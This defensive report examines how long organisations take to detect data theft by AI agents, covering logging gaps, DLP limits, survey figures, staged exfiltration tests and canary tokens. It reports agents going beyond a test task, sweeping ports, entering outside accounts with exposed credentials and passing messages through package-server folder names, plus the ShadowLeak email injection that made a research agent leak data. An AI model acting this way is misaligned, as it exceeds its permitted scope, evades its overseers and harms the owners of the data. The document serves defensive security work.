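In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the access 44 to 74 days after it happened, depending on which day in August it found out. It told the government 10 to 40 days later. Unless the agency that runs the portal had already noticed the access itself, it found out after 84 days.

Anthropic's dates give only an upper limit on the time it took to notice. From April to 30 July, when the public found out, is between 91 and 120 days, but a company normally knows about a breach for some time before it publishes anything.

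The GTG-1002 case has no known first transfer, so it can't be used to calculate detection latency. The company that supplied the model noticed the campaign, and it could see the prompts and tool calls. If an outside attacker ran an open model on private hardware, no such supplier would be able to notice.

### Missing signals and misread ones

An organisation can be slow to notice because no signal reaches anyone, or because people misjudge the signals they get. Both happened at OpenAI. In May, June and early July, staff saw signs of what the agents were doing but underestimated those signs. According to OpenAI, no alert fired from 8 July to 19 July.

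The weekend at Hugging Face was another case of misjudged signals, although there the alerting system was mainly responsible for giving them too little weight. The known dates don't show what caused the delays for the Medicare portal, the Anthropic evaluations and the Gemini tests, because a gap of several weeks could occur whether the logs were empty or contained a clear warning that nobody read.

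Some owners of smaller accounts may have had no useful sign of an intrusion. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and that it was notifying service owners. In two of the accounts, the agents only read data. Logging in with valid credentials and reading data closely resembles normal use, so an owner who didn't check where the login came from would have had little other evidence of the intrusion.

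Where there was no signal, an organisation needs new records or rules to produce one. OpenAI is adding sensors on its machines, planted traps and checks for exfiltration. These would have done little on 27 June. Even if the port-sweep alert had arrived an hour sooner with twice as much evidence, the on-call staff would probably still have let the run continue, because they already knew which agents were responsible and roughly what they were doing. They had no rule that agents breaking out of their assigned task must stop, even when the task is a test.

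## Why most organisations cannot give an answer

OpenAI and Hugging Face could work out how long they took to notice because both had detailed records and spent weeks studying them. An organisation can usually say when somebody recognised a theft, because people remember it or sent messages about it. But it needs records to establish when the first transfer happened, and it may lack them for several reasons.

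### Agents that nobody has listed

A security team that doesn't know an agent exists can't switch on its logs or learn which sites it normally contacts. The team needs an inventory that lists each agent's owner, account, permissions and location. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes research on cloud security, found in a survey commissioned by the identity company Strata that 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents and 32% had a record that wasn't real-time. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure.

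Agents are easy to miss because many arrive without a purchase or a formal launch. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives three examples: a plugin, a new setting in software the company already uses, and a quick script that gains access to several systems. An agent can also be forgotten once it is no longer needed, and may then keep its permissions for years. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals (2026), only 21% reported having a formal process for retiring agents.

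The Alliance distinguishes between having a reasonable sense of what is running, which is enough for daily operations, and being confident that every agent is known and under control. Detecting theft requires something close to that confidence. A company that monitors 95 of its 100 agents can still miss a theft by one of the other five.

### Actions under someone else's name

Even when a company knows about an agent and logs its activity, the log may show only the employee whose account the agent used. BRG's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026), which summarises an interview with the consultant Amy Worley, lists two other things that make it hard to trace an action to one agent: keys that several programs share, and agent features that vendors switch on by default.

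Suppose 12 agents use one key to read a customer database, and the database's log shows that the key read 40,000 records overnight. The log is complete, but it can't show which agent read them. An investigator would have to search the activity records of all 12 agents, if those exist. If each agent had its own key, the log would have identified the agent immediately.

Personal accounts create another gap, because when an employee signs in to an AI service with a personal account on a company laptop, the provider's record of the session belongs to the employee. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,253 people, estimates that 88% of organisations can't tell personal AI accounts from corporate ones. The two kinds of account often use the same domain, so they look the same in DNS logs and flow records.

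### Logs that are off, outside the plan or already gone

Claude Code and Codex export no telemetry until somebody turns it on, and only certain plans, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, provide the fullest records. A small company on a cheaper plan can therefore have far less evidence after a theft than a bank using the same agent.

Even the right plan doesn't guarantee a record. When Anthropic added Claude Code sessions to the records available through its Compliance API, it excluded Claude Code on the web (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). If two employees gave Claude Code the same task, one on a laptop and one in a browser, only the laptop session would leave a transcript.

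Coverage also changes quickly. A security team that checked in the spring would have found no Cowork activity in Anthropic's audit systems, which MintMCP's *Claude Cowork audit logging gap* called an architectural limitation. If the team hasn't checked since, it may be missing records it could now get by changing a setting.

Even a company that keeps a log may lose it before anyone investigates. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, an export covers the past 180 days and leaves out the titles and content of chats. The mean time to identify a breach in IBM's latest study was 183 days, and an export made on day 183 would miss the first three days of the breach. The session transcripts last much longer.

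Keeping logs for only a short time can also make detection look faster than it was, because the oldest records are deleted first. If a theft starts on 1 January and the company recognises it on 1 September, the true delay is 243 days. If the logs go back only 90 days, the earliest evidence dates from 3 June. An investigator who takes that date as the start of the theft will report a delay of 90 days, although the records show only that it was at least 90 days.

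### Encrypted traffic and agents in a vendor's cloud

Encryption hides the content of a transfer from the firewall, and encrypted DNS to an outside resolver can hide the destination's name from the company's DNS log. A company can still see the content before it is encrypted by monitoring the browser and the endpoint, as Gartner analyst Andrew Bales recommends in IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* Encryption is therefore mainly a problem for companies that monitor only their network.

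Endpoint monitoring doesn't help if the agent runs on a vendor's servers. In September 2025 the security company Radware (2025) disclosed a flaw called ShadowLeak in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. Radware showed that a malicious email could make the agent send sensitive data to an attacker, even if the user never opened the email. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's cloud, so the transfer didn't cross the customer's network.

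In the earlier customer-list example, one upload could leave up to five kinds of record on the company's side. With ShadowLeak, the tool call, the DNS lookup, the connection and the upload all happened at OpenAI. The customer might have had a record of the agent reading email, if its email provider logged that, but the agent was allowed to read email. Radware says such attacks are nearly impossible for a business customer to detect. Radware sells security products, but the location of the records supports its claim.

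Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI told the company about the fix 77 days later, on 3 September. That interval is how long the repair took, and Radware reports only its own demonstration, not a real theft. If an attacker had found the flaw first, customers would have depended on OpenAI to notice and tell them. The compliance logs OpenAI now offers could help an Enterprise customer in a similar case only if they include the agent's outgoing requests.

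### Why DLP misses agents

Companies designed their data loss prevention (DLP) rules around how employees take data. Bales describes the usual pattern as a user opening information, downloading it and sending it to someone outside the company. An agent can connect directly to a data source through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data, and pass what it reads to another service. A rule triggered by a download followed by an email may not detect this.

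The content is also harder to recognise. Many DLP tools search for fixed patterns of characters, which works well for payment card numbers. ESG's *Gen AI Application Deployments Inhibited by Data Loss Risk* argues that this approach works poorly for generative AI, because much of the sensitive material is intellectual property and free text, and that redeploying these tools tends to produce many false alarms. Summaries are a further problem because they modify the original data, and only 9% of organisations can reliably recognise sensitive data after it has been modified, according to Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Unified Data Security Report*.

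Companies also enforce their rules more strictly on older routes for taking data out. *Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 433 IT and security professionals, published in October 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance with Jazz, which sells DLP tools. Generative AI was the top exfiltration risk for 48% of respondents, but only 22% of organisations strictly blocked it. Only 10% of respondents chose removable media such as USB sticks, yet 31% of organisations strictly blocked those. This may be rational, because blocking USB sticks inconveniences few people, while blocking AI tools would stop a lot of legitimate work. But it means the strictest rules cover a route that an agent is unlikely to use.

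Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), a vendor's survey of 459 people, found a similar gap. AI was in production at 64% of organisations, while 27% used technical controls to enforce AI-specific data loss prevention rules.

### No single owner

To work out how long detection took, an organisation may need network logs from the IT department, alerts from the security team and an explanation of the agent's task from the department that uses it. Unless one of them is responsible for combining these into a dated account of each incident, probably nobody will write one.

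The research and consulting firm EMA (2026) asked 225 IT and business leaders who owns the risk that AI poses to data. Of these, 30.2% named IT departments, 29.8% security teams, 20% chief data officers and 18.7% committees. The answers show that companies assign the risk differently, but not that any particular company has neglected it. A committee is the most worrying answer because an investigator needs one person who can obtain a log the same day.

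### What the 16% and the 29% measure

The Jazz survey comes closest to measuring whether organisations notice data leaving, but sources report its most quoted result differently. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 16% of respondents who had experienced data loss said "DLP blocked their most significant incident before data left the organization". IT Brew describes the same result as 16% of reported detections, and adds that DLP caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left.

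The Alliance's wording describes one incident per respondent, far fewer than all detections. About 73% of the organisations had a confirmed data loss in the previous two years. If the 16% applies to that group, it represents about 51 of 316 people. A person asked for their most significant incident will usually choose one where data got out, and may not think of the hundreds of uploads the software stopped. The result therefore can't show that DLP stops only 16% of attempted thefts.

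The more informative figure is the 29% of respondents who "could routinely produce a 30-day report showing sensitive data sent to GenAI tools". This names a concrete task, so respondents had less room to interpret the question generously, although nobody had to produce the report. If the 433 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so the true share would still be well below half. However, they may not be typical of organisations in general, and most were from the United States and Canada.

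A company in the other 71% may still have the underlying records, but in three systems, and need an analyst to spend a week combining them. The survey also covers data that employees send to chatbots, so a company could produce the report and still miss an agent's upload to a file-sharing site.

### Where the 79% comes from

Borah (2026) writes in *Shadow AI Agents* that 79% of organisations lack visibility into their AI agents and the systems connected to them through MCP. The article attributes this figure to unnamed "recent enterprise research", but it almost certainly comes from a survey of more than 100 security leaders by Akto, a company that sells agent security and employs Borah. Akto published the article before it appeared on the Cloud Security Alliance's website.

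Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) found that 21% of organisations had a fully maintained, up-to-date inventory of their agents and MCP connections. Another Akto publication, *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025* (Vineet, 2025), subtracted this from 100% and concluded that 79% of enterprises had blind spots, without mentioning the inventory. TechIntelPro's *Akto’s 2025 Report* (2025) went further and described the 21% as having full visibility into agents' actions or data access. It gave the sample as "hundreds" of security leaders. Akto's survey also found that 79% had no governance policy for agents, but this is a separate result from the 79% said to have blind spots.

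Akto's data show only that about four in five respondents (79%) to a small vendor survey had no complete, current list of their agents. A company that had listed 199 of its 200 agents would count towards that 79%. Vineet also reports that 38% of organisations monitor AI traffic from end to end, including prompts, tool calls and outputs. Even if the 21% with a complete list all do this, another 17% of the sample monitor the traffic without one. It makes little sense to describe those companies as lacking visibility.

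### Whether "most" is justified

The survey results differ partly because each survey defines visibility differently. Two more surveys also asked about incidents. The security company BlackFog commissioned a survey of 400 security decision-makers at large British and American companies, which Mitchell (2026) covers in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked financial organisations about AI incidents in a survey commissioned by Anjuna, which sells software for controlling agents.

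| Survey | Respondents | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Jazz | 433 IT and security professionals | Could routinely report a month of sensitive data sent to AI tools | 29% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Had high confidence in their visibility into agents | 68% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | Same | Had discovered an unknown agent in the past year | 82% |
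| Akto | More than 100 security leaders | Had a complete, current inventory of agents | 21% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Anjuna | Financial organisations | Were unsure whether an AI security incident had occurred | 21% |
| BlackFog, via Mitchell | 400 security decision-makers | Had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools | 47% |

None of these questions covers how long an organisation takes to notice a theft. A company with a perfect inventory could still miss one if nobody reads its alerts. A company without an inventory could catch an agent's upload within minutes because the upload went to an unfamiliar site.

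Confidence is a particularly poor measure. In the Token Security survey, 68% expressed high confidence and 82% had found an unknown agent, so at least half the respondents did both. Confidence figures also depend on how the publisher counts the answers. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), the share of security chiefs expressing confidence falls below 30% if it includes only those who "strongly agree".

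The Alliance's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents said they had discovered previously unknown agents, which they now know about. A company will probably find some if it searches every week, but will report none if it never searches. The figure is good evidence that inventories are often incomplete, but it doesn't show which companies are worst at keeping them.

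The sponsors all sell products that address the problem their survey found. Token Security paid for its survey and helped write the questions, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Jazz calls rule-based DLP "broken" and sells a replacement. These commercial interests influence the choice of questions and headline results, though they don't make the answers false.

No official survey appears to ask whether organisations could detect a theft by an AI agent. The most independent figure comes from a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey of 5,000 adults, reported by IT Brew, in which 32% of people who use AI at work said they had shared sensitive information with an AI tool without their employer knowing. At that rate, a company with 50 AI users would have about 16 such people. Some employees may be wrong about what their employer knows, and pasting text into a chatbot is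 not the same as an agent taking a database. But if the employees are even roughly right, most sizeable companies have had disclosures they didn't notice.

The Anjuna survey gives weaker support. Only 21% of respondents said they didn't know whether an AI security incident had occurred, about as many as the 20% who knew of one. The survey can't show how many of the rest had no incident and how many had one without noticing it.

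Most organisations probably have too few cases to calculate their own detection latency. An average would require several confirmed thefts by agents, each with a known start time. In the Jazz survey, 27% of organisations had no confirmed data loss of any kind in two years, and thefts by agents were only a small part of the losses at the others. Even a company with excellent records may have nothing to average, so the lack of a figure doesn't prove that its monitoring is poor.

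### Missing records or unused ones

Some people in the industry think many companies already hold the evidence but don't combine it or act on it, contrary to the usual complaint that they lack visibility. The Cybersecurity Insiders report on data security says security teams have a "continuity problem", not a tooling problem, because they lose track of data as it moves between systems. Cribl's *Stop guessing what your AI did* describes two streams of records for Claude Cowork. One shows the tools and files the agent used and who approved each action, and the other covers administrative events such as changes to policies and memberships. A company that collects both but never links them may miss that an administrator loosened a policy an hour before an agent used the new permission.

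The strongest evidence for this view comes from investigations. In many of its cases, Palo Alto Networks found signs of the attack in the victim's existing logs. Hugging Face's defences produced signals that nobody connected in time, and OpenAI's staff investigated a genuine alert on 27 June but let the run continue.

Some organisations have tools that can detect at least part of the problem, but limited time or authority to respond. In the Jazz survey, 54% of respondents were handling alerts that mostly turned out to be false. Business teams had objected to the enforcement of data loss prevention at 71% of organisations, and 54% of all respondents had softened it. In the Token Security survey, 24% said their organisation requires a log entry when an agent exceeds its scope, while only 11% said it blocks the action automatically.

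In BlackFog's survey, 77% of organisations that had an incident said an approved AI tool was involved. A company can arrange to log a tool it has approved, but it may not have turned the logs on or bought a plan that includes them. Companies are more likely to notice incidents involving tools they monitor, so the survey may undercount leaks through unapproved tools.

Investigations have a similar bias. An investigator can find overlooked evidence only if somebody kept it, and a theft that left no record may never be investigated. The cases therefore exaggerate how often the evidence was available. In some ransomware cases, Sophos's investigators could neither confirm nor rule out data theft, largely because firewall logs were missing. In the Alliance's survey of 210 professionals, reported in IDM's *Unstructured Data Outpacing Security Controls*, 23% of organisations couldn't scan their unstructured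 data, such as documents and emails, at all. A company that doesn't know which files are sensitive will struggle to recognise their theft, however well it combines its logs.

Each diagnosis fits some agents better than others. If an agent runs on a company laptop with company accounts, several systems probably record parts of its activity, and the investigations suggest that connecting those records and responding to them is the harder problem. Better analysis can't help with an agent in a vendor's cloud or on an employee's personal account if the company never receives the records. A company with both kinds of agent should find out which kind handles its most sensitive data before deciding whether to buy more logs or hire someone to read the ones it has.

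## How an organisation can measure its own detection time

Few organisations have had enough thefts by agents to calculate an average delay, but any organisation can stage some. Because the organisation chooses when a staged theft starts, it doesn't have to reconstruct the start time from incomplete logs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already runs larger tests, known as red team assessments, in which its staff attack an organisation with the organisation's permission. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes their purpose as assessing detection and response. AttackIQ's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-326A)* (2024) reports that in one assessment the team sent 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside computer.

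### Staging a theft

1. List the agents and the routes by which each could send data out, such as websites, email, approved cloud services and DNS lookups. The list will be incomplete, so start with the agents that can read the most sensitive data.

2. Get written permission from the owners of the systems, and from the vendor if an agent runs on a vendor's servers. Choose a coordinator outside the security team who knows the schedule and can stop the exercise, for example if analysts are about to shut down a production server.

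3. Make up the data. Fake customer records should look real enough for DLP tools to recognise, and each run needs its own marker so that the coordinator can trace a copy. No detection rule should look for the marker, because the exercise would then measure only that rule.

4. Set up a destination that the organisation owns, outside its normal network, and have it log every arrival. Each run needs a domain that nobody in the company has contacted before, because a rule for first-seen domains can fire only once for each. Some of the domains should be several years old, or the results will mostly reflect the rule for new registrations.

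5. Have a test agent send the file. It should be the product that employees use, with the same settings, since a specially written script would leave different traces. Its credentials should open only the fake data. OpenAI's evaluations showed that an agent can go well beyond a test, so the coordinator should watch the run. If the agent refuses or stops to ask for approval, record that separately, because nothing has left.

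6. Record the five moments, from first transfer to containment. The destination's log gives the first transfer, the SIEM gives the alert, and the analyst's notes give recognition. For containment, check that another transfer would fail.

7. After a fixed period, such as 24 hours, tell the analysts about any run they missed and search the logs for traces of it. Then repeat the exercise on other days and at other hours, again without warning.

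Analysts may take an alert less seriously if they know it comes from a test, as OpenAI's responders may have done on 27 June 2026. The Record's *CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught* reports that only certain staff at the organisation had high-level details of the three-month assessment in 2022.

The gaps between the five moments show which part of the delay to shorten. If the alert came after 12 minutes and recognition after three hours, buying faster logs would save at most 12 minutes. For missed runs, the search in step 7 shows what to fix. The organisation needs another log if no system recorded the transfer, or a new rule if a log held the evidence but no rule fired. Neither a new log nor a new rule would have helped if an analyst closed a genuine alert.

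A short exercise can underrate detectors that learn what is normal. Wazuh, which makes an open-source SIEM, notes that Amazon's GuardDuty bases its exfiltration findings on an account's usual behaviour, and that a brief lab session may not establish that baseline. An organisation can avoid this problem by giving the test agent ordinary work for a few weeks first. GuardDuty can also produce a sample finding on request, but that tests only what happens after detection.

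OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* explains that in CISA's assessments, the team first tries to avoid detection and then tries to provoke a response. A company testing itself for the first time could start with the second phase, for example by sending a large file to an unfamiliar site at midday. If nobody notices that, there is little point in testing anything harder to detect.

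### A grid of agents and routes

The results below are invented. Each filled cell covers three runs, with a limit of 24 hours.

| Agent | Unfamiliar website | Personal account on an approved service | DNS lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a company server | Noticed after 6, 9 and 14 minutes | Not noticed in three runs | |
| Office agent on a laptop | Noticed after 25, 41 and 180 minutes | Not noticed in three runs | |
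| Research agent on a vendor's servers | | | |

An empty cell means that nobody has tested the combination, so its detection time is unknown. "Not noticed", by contrast, is a test result. If a test has shown that a route is blocked, the company should write that in the cell.

The coding agent's DNS cell is empty because the team believes its resolver answers only approved names. One test run would check this, and the AgentCore case shows why the test is worthwhile. The office agent needs its own DNS test even if the server passes, because the laptop may use a different resolver at home.

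The three empty cells in the bottom row are harder to fill because the company needs the vendor's permission to run a test and the vendor's records to notice the transfer. If the vendor agrees to a test but supplies no record of outgoing requests, the company will probably have to write "not noticed" for the website and the personal account. Only the vendor can see the DNS lookups, so the company can ask whether the vendor has tested that route and will share the result.

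### Canary tokens

An exercise measures detection only on the days when somebody runs it, but a canary token (a planted fake) can raise an alert on any day. Thinkst Canary's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken* describes a common kind, a set of AWS keys that a company leaves in private code or on a developer's machine. A thief who tries the keys leaves an entry in Amazon's logs, which triggers an alert. Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* gives a delay of 2 to 30 minutes for those logs.

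The software company Grafana Labs caught a real intruder this way. Its *Grafana security update* (2025) reports that one of the company's thousands of canary tokens triggered an alert on Saturday 26 April 2025. The intruder had exploited a flawed GitHub workflow to copy secrets, then ran TruffleHog, a program that checks whether stolen keys work. TruffleHog made the GetCallerIdentity call that one of Elastic's rules also detects. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that the company contained the intrusion "within minutes". That time appears to start when the intruder tested the key, so it excludes any delay between the theft and the test. Grafana Labs sells the software that passed on the alert, but its account is specific enough to be credible.

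False alarms are rare because employees and programs have no reason to use a fake key. By contrast, The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that ordinary alerts about AI rose by 685% between February and June 2026 and that 94.1% were noise. Tokens can still cause some false alarms. A handful of Grafana's employees set some off by looking around, and automated scanners can trigger tokens in public code. An approved coding agent might also try a planted key it finds while fixing a fault. That wouldn't be theft, but the company would want to know that its agent tries any key it finds.

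Announcing the tokens prevents some of these accidents but can warn a dishonest employee. Grafana suggests listing common token names and locations in the company's wiki, but an agent with access to the wiki could read that list too.

A planted key can't reveal a theft if nobody tries to use the key. If an agent copies a folder containing the key but the thief only wants the customer list, the key may never trigger an alert. It also won't trigger one if the agent leaves it out of the copy. The same limits apply to a fake customer planted in a real list. An export of only this year's buyers may omit the fake customer, and a summary of the list almost certainly will.

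Other tokens raise an alert when someone reads them. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) suggests using a database record that triggers when anyone queries it, and a web address in internal documents that triggers when anyone looks it up. *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (Thinkst, 2025) describes decoy databases and storage that work similarly. These can warn a company before a thief uses anything, but only if the thief accesses the decoy. A backup program or indexing agent that reads everything could also set them off.

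Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for the chance of catching an agent that leaks one credential chosen at random:

chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials in the agent's view, k is the number of fakes, and β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked fake. With four real credentials, six fakes and a 10% miss rate, the chance of detecting a leak is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Doubling the fakes to 12 raises it only to about 68%. The detector scans the agent's output for the fakes, so it doesn't have to wait for a thief to use one.

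The formula's weak point is its assumption that an attacker chooses credentials at random, as Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge. If something nearby shows which credential a real tool uses, an attacker can take that one and avoid the fakes. Scanners can also identify some fakes. Grafana found that TruffleHog recognises free canary tokens without trying them. *PHANTOM* (2026) proposes a score for how believable a token is, partly to counter scanners that look for familiar patterns.

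Tokens also depend on logs that record their use. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, from another company that sells tokens, warns that AWS's CloudTrail doesn't record every request. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a gap that could have let an attacker use a planted key without setting off an alarm. Thinkst closed it by comparing CloudTrail with AWS's separate record of when each key was last used. A company should test a few of its tokens after planting them, and again after changing its logging.

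A fast alert doesn't guarantee a fast end to the theft. Grafana had another intrusion in May 2026. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* dates the first malicious code to 19:21 UTC on 11 May, and the company detected the activity that day. Grafana Labs says it replaced many access tokens but missed one, which the intruders used to reach its code repositories. A ransom demand arrived on 16 May. An exercise that measured only the time taken to recognise the intrusion would have recorded this as a success.

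### Reading a dozen results

Analysts noticed six of the 12 runs in the grid, after 6, 9, 14, 25, 41 and 180 minutes, and did not notice the other six within a day. The mean for the noticed runs is about 46 minutes. Reporting this to a manager as the "average detection time" would be misleading, because it leaves out half the thefts.

The median detection time can include runs that the analysts didn't notice within a day. With the 12 runs in order of detection time, the sixth took 180 minutes and the seventh still hadn't been noticed after a day. The median lies between these two, so it is at least 180 minutes. Taking the midpoint, as is usual, would put it above 810 minutes, but the exercise can't give an exact value because nobody knows when, if ever, the analysts would have noticed the seventh run.

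It is clearer to report the share noticed by a given time:

| Time since first transfer | Runs noticed | Share of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 25% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 42% |
| 24 hours | 6 | 50% |

This works only if every run has the same time limit. If the coordinator ended some runs early, the organisation can still include them by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that counts each run only for as long as it lasted.

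Twelve runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If each had the same chance of being noticed within a day, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would be about 21% to 79%. But the chance clearly differed by route, since analysts noticed every upload to an unfamiliar website and none to a personal account. The overall rate of 50% therefore describes neither route, and the company would learn more by reporting the two separately, even with only six runs for each.

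Suppose the company now tests the personal-account route 10 more times and notices none. The true chance of noticing may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of missing all 10 is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that it would notice no more than about 26% of such thefts. After 30 unnoticed runs, that limit would fall to just under 10%. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

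The same arithmetic applies to good results. If analysts notice all 10 runs, the company can be 95% confident only that it would notice at least 74% of similar runs, so it might still miss one theft in four. For three successes out of three, as in two of the grid's cells, the lower bound at the same confidence is 37%.

Small samples also make improvements hard to prove. Suppose the company adds a rule and notices nine of the next 12 runs, up from six of the previous 12. Even if the rule made no difference, an improvement at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The company could find out whether the rule helped faster by checking which runs it flagged than by doing more statistics.

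These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but often they are not. Twelve uploads from one laptop in one afternoon mostly test the same rule and the same analyst, and an analyst who catches the first will be looking for the second. Spreading the runs over several weeks helps, and some should fall at weekends, when Hugging Face's alerting fell short.

### What simulated attacks have found

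Companies that sell attack simulation have far larger samples. Their customers run harmless imitations of known attacks on their own systems, and the software records whether anything blocked, logged or reported them. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) covers more than 338 million simulations run between January and June 2026. Customers' systems logged 58% of the simulated attacks and raised an alert for 14%. If every attack that raised an alert was also logged, about three quarters of the logged attacks produced no alert.

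These rates cover all kinds of attack. Picus's published summaries give no separate alert rate for exfiltration, only how often controls stopped it. *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence* (Mitchell, 2026) gives 7% for 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports 3% for 2025 and 9% for 2024. These figures don't show how often somebody noticed the theft, because a company can detect a transfer it failed to block.

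More logging doesn't seem to have produced more alerts. Underhill (2026) reports in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* that the share of attacks that were logged rose from 54% to 58% in a year, while the alert rate stayed at 14%. Performance issues accounted for 49% of the problems with detection rules, and log collection issues for 41%. This suggests that many companies hold evidence they don't use, but missing records are nearly as common a problem.

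The *2026 State of the Breach Report* (2026) from SafeBreach, a rival vendor, found that DLP tools blocked about 70% of the threats tested against them, ten times Picus's figure for exfiltration. The two figures probably measure different things. Picus counts how many simulated thefts a customer's controls stopped, while SafeBreach counts how often one type of control blocked the tests customers chose to run on it.

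The SafeBreach report has its own problems. It counts an attack as detected if a control merely logged it. Its introduction mentions more than 1.8 million simulations, but the report credits DLP tools alone with 16.4 million blocked actions and doesn't explain how the two totals relate. It gives a blocking rate of 63% for a Russian military-intelligence campaign and 53% for the Ghost ransomware, then swaps the two figures two pages later.

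Both vendors sell the continuous testing that their reports recommend, and both samples consist of their own customers. The number of organisations in each sample matters more than the total number of simulations, because a customer that repeats one simulation every hour adds thousands to the total but little new information.

Neither report measures AI agents or how long an organisation takes to recognise a simulated theft. A company can't use the 14% as its own detection rate, but it can compare that figure with the results of its own exercise. If the true alert rate for its agents were 14%, there would be about a 22% chance that 10 runs produced no alert.

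### Testing the investigation

An exercise can also measure whether analysts, or the AI systems that help them, can work out afterwards what happened. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for teams of AI agents. The benchmark, SOC-bench, is based on the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. One of its five tasks, Mouse, concerns data theft. The AI system receives captured network packets, firewall logs and records from Windows and Linux machines, and has to answer five questions worth 20 points each.

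| Question | Answer that earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Did exfiltration occur? | The correct yes or no |
| When did it start? | Within 5 minutes |
| How much data left? | Within 10 gigabytes |
| Which machines were involved? | No more than three missing or wrongly added |
| Which protocols carried the data? | All of them, with no wrong ones |

The paper sets out a conceptual design and doesn't report results for any AI system. A high score on the benchmark would show that a system can establish when a theft began, but not that it can shorten detection time, because the benchmark doesn't reward speed within each stage of the test.

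Some of the tolerances suit a large ransomware attack but not theft by one agent. If an agent took a 12-megabyte customer list, an answer of zero gigabytes would earn full marks for volume. A system that named the right laptop and three uninvolved ones would earn full marks for identifying machines. The data sources also leave out cloud audit logs and the agent's own record.

After running its own exercise, a company can reuse the questions with tighter error limits, such as 1 megabyte and no wrongly identified machines. The destination's log provides the correct answers. The exercise should include some periods without a theft, because otherwise a system that always answers "yes" would get a perfect score on the first question. Repeating the investigation 90 days later, using only the logs that remain, would show how much the company could still reconstruct if it noticed a theft late.

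### Capable adversaries

A capable thief would look for a route with no monitoring instead of working through the company's list of routes as a test agent does. In the grid, a thief who knew the company's defences would use a personal account and avoid the rules that caught the website uploads. The worst cell is therefore a better guide to this kind of thief than the average. Even the worst cell may be too optimistic, because the list can be incomplete. OpenAI's agents passed messages through folder names on a package server, a route that few companies would have thought to include.

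Small changes of method can also defeat a control that does well in tests. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports Picus data on a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords. Controls blocked the most familiar of the tool's methods 94% of the time, but blocked another only 3% of the time. A company that tested only the familiar method would have thought itself almost fully protected.

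Slow attacks are also difficult to simulate. CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessment of a federal agency in 2023 lasted eight months because it imitated a long-term attack by a foreign state, according to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024). A 24-hour exercise can't show whether analysts would notice an agent that takes a few records a week, or an intruder who spends months learning which logs the company reads.

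Failing an exercise is therefore stronger evidence than passing one. In the 2022 assessment, CISA (2023) found that an organisation with a "mature cyber posture" never detected the team, even when the team tried to trigger a response. An organisation that fails such a test is unlikely to notice an intruder who is trying to hide.
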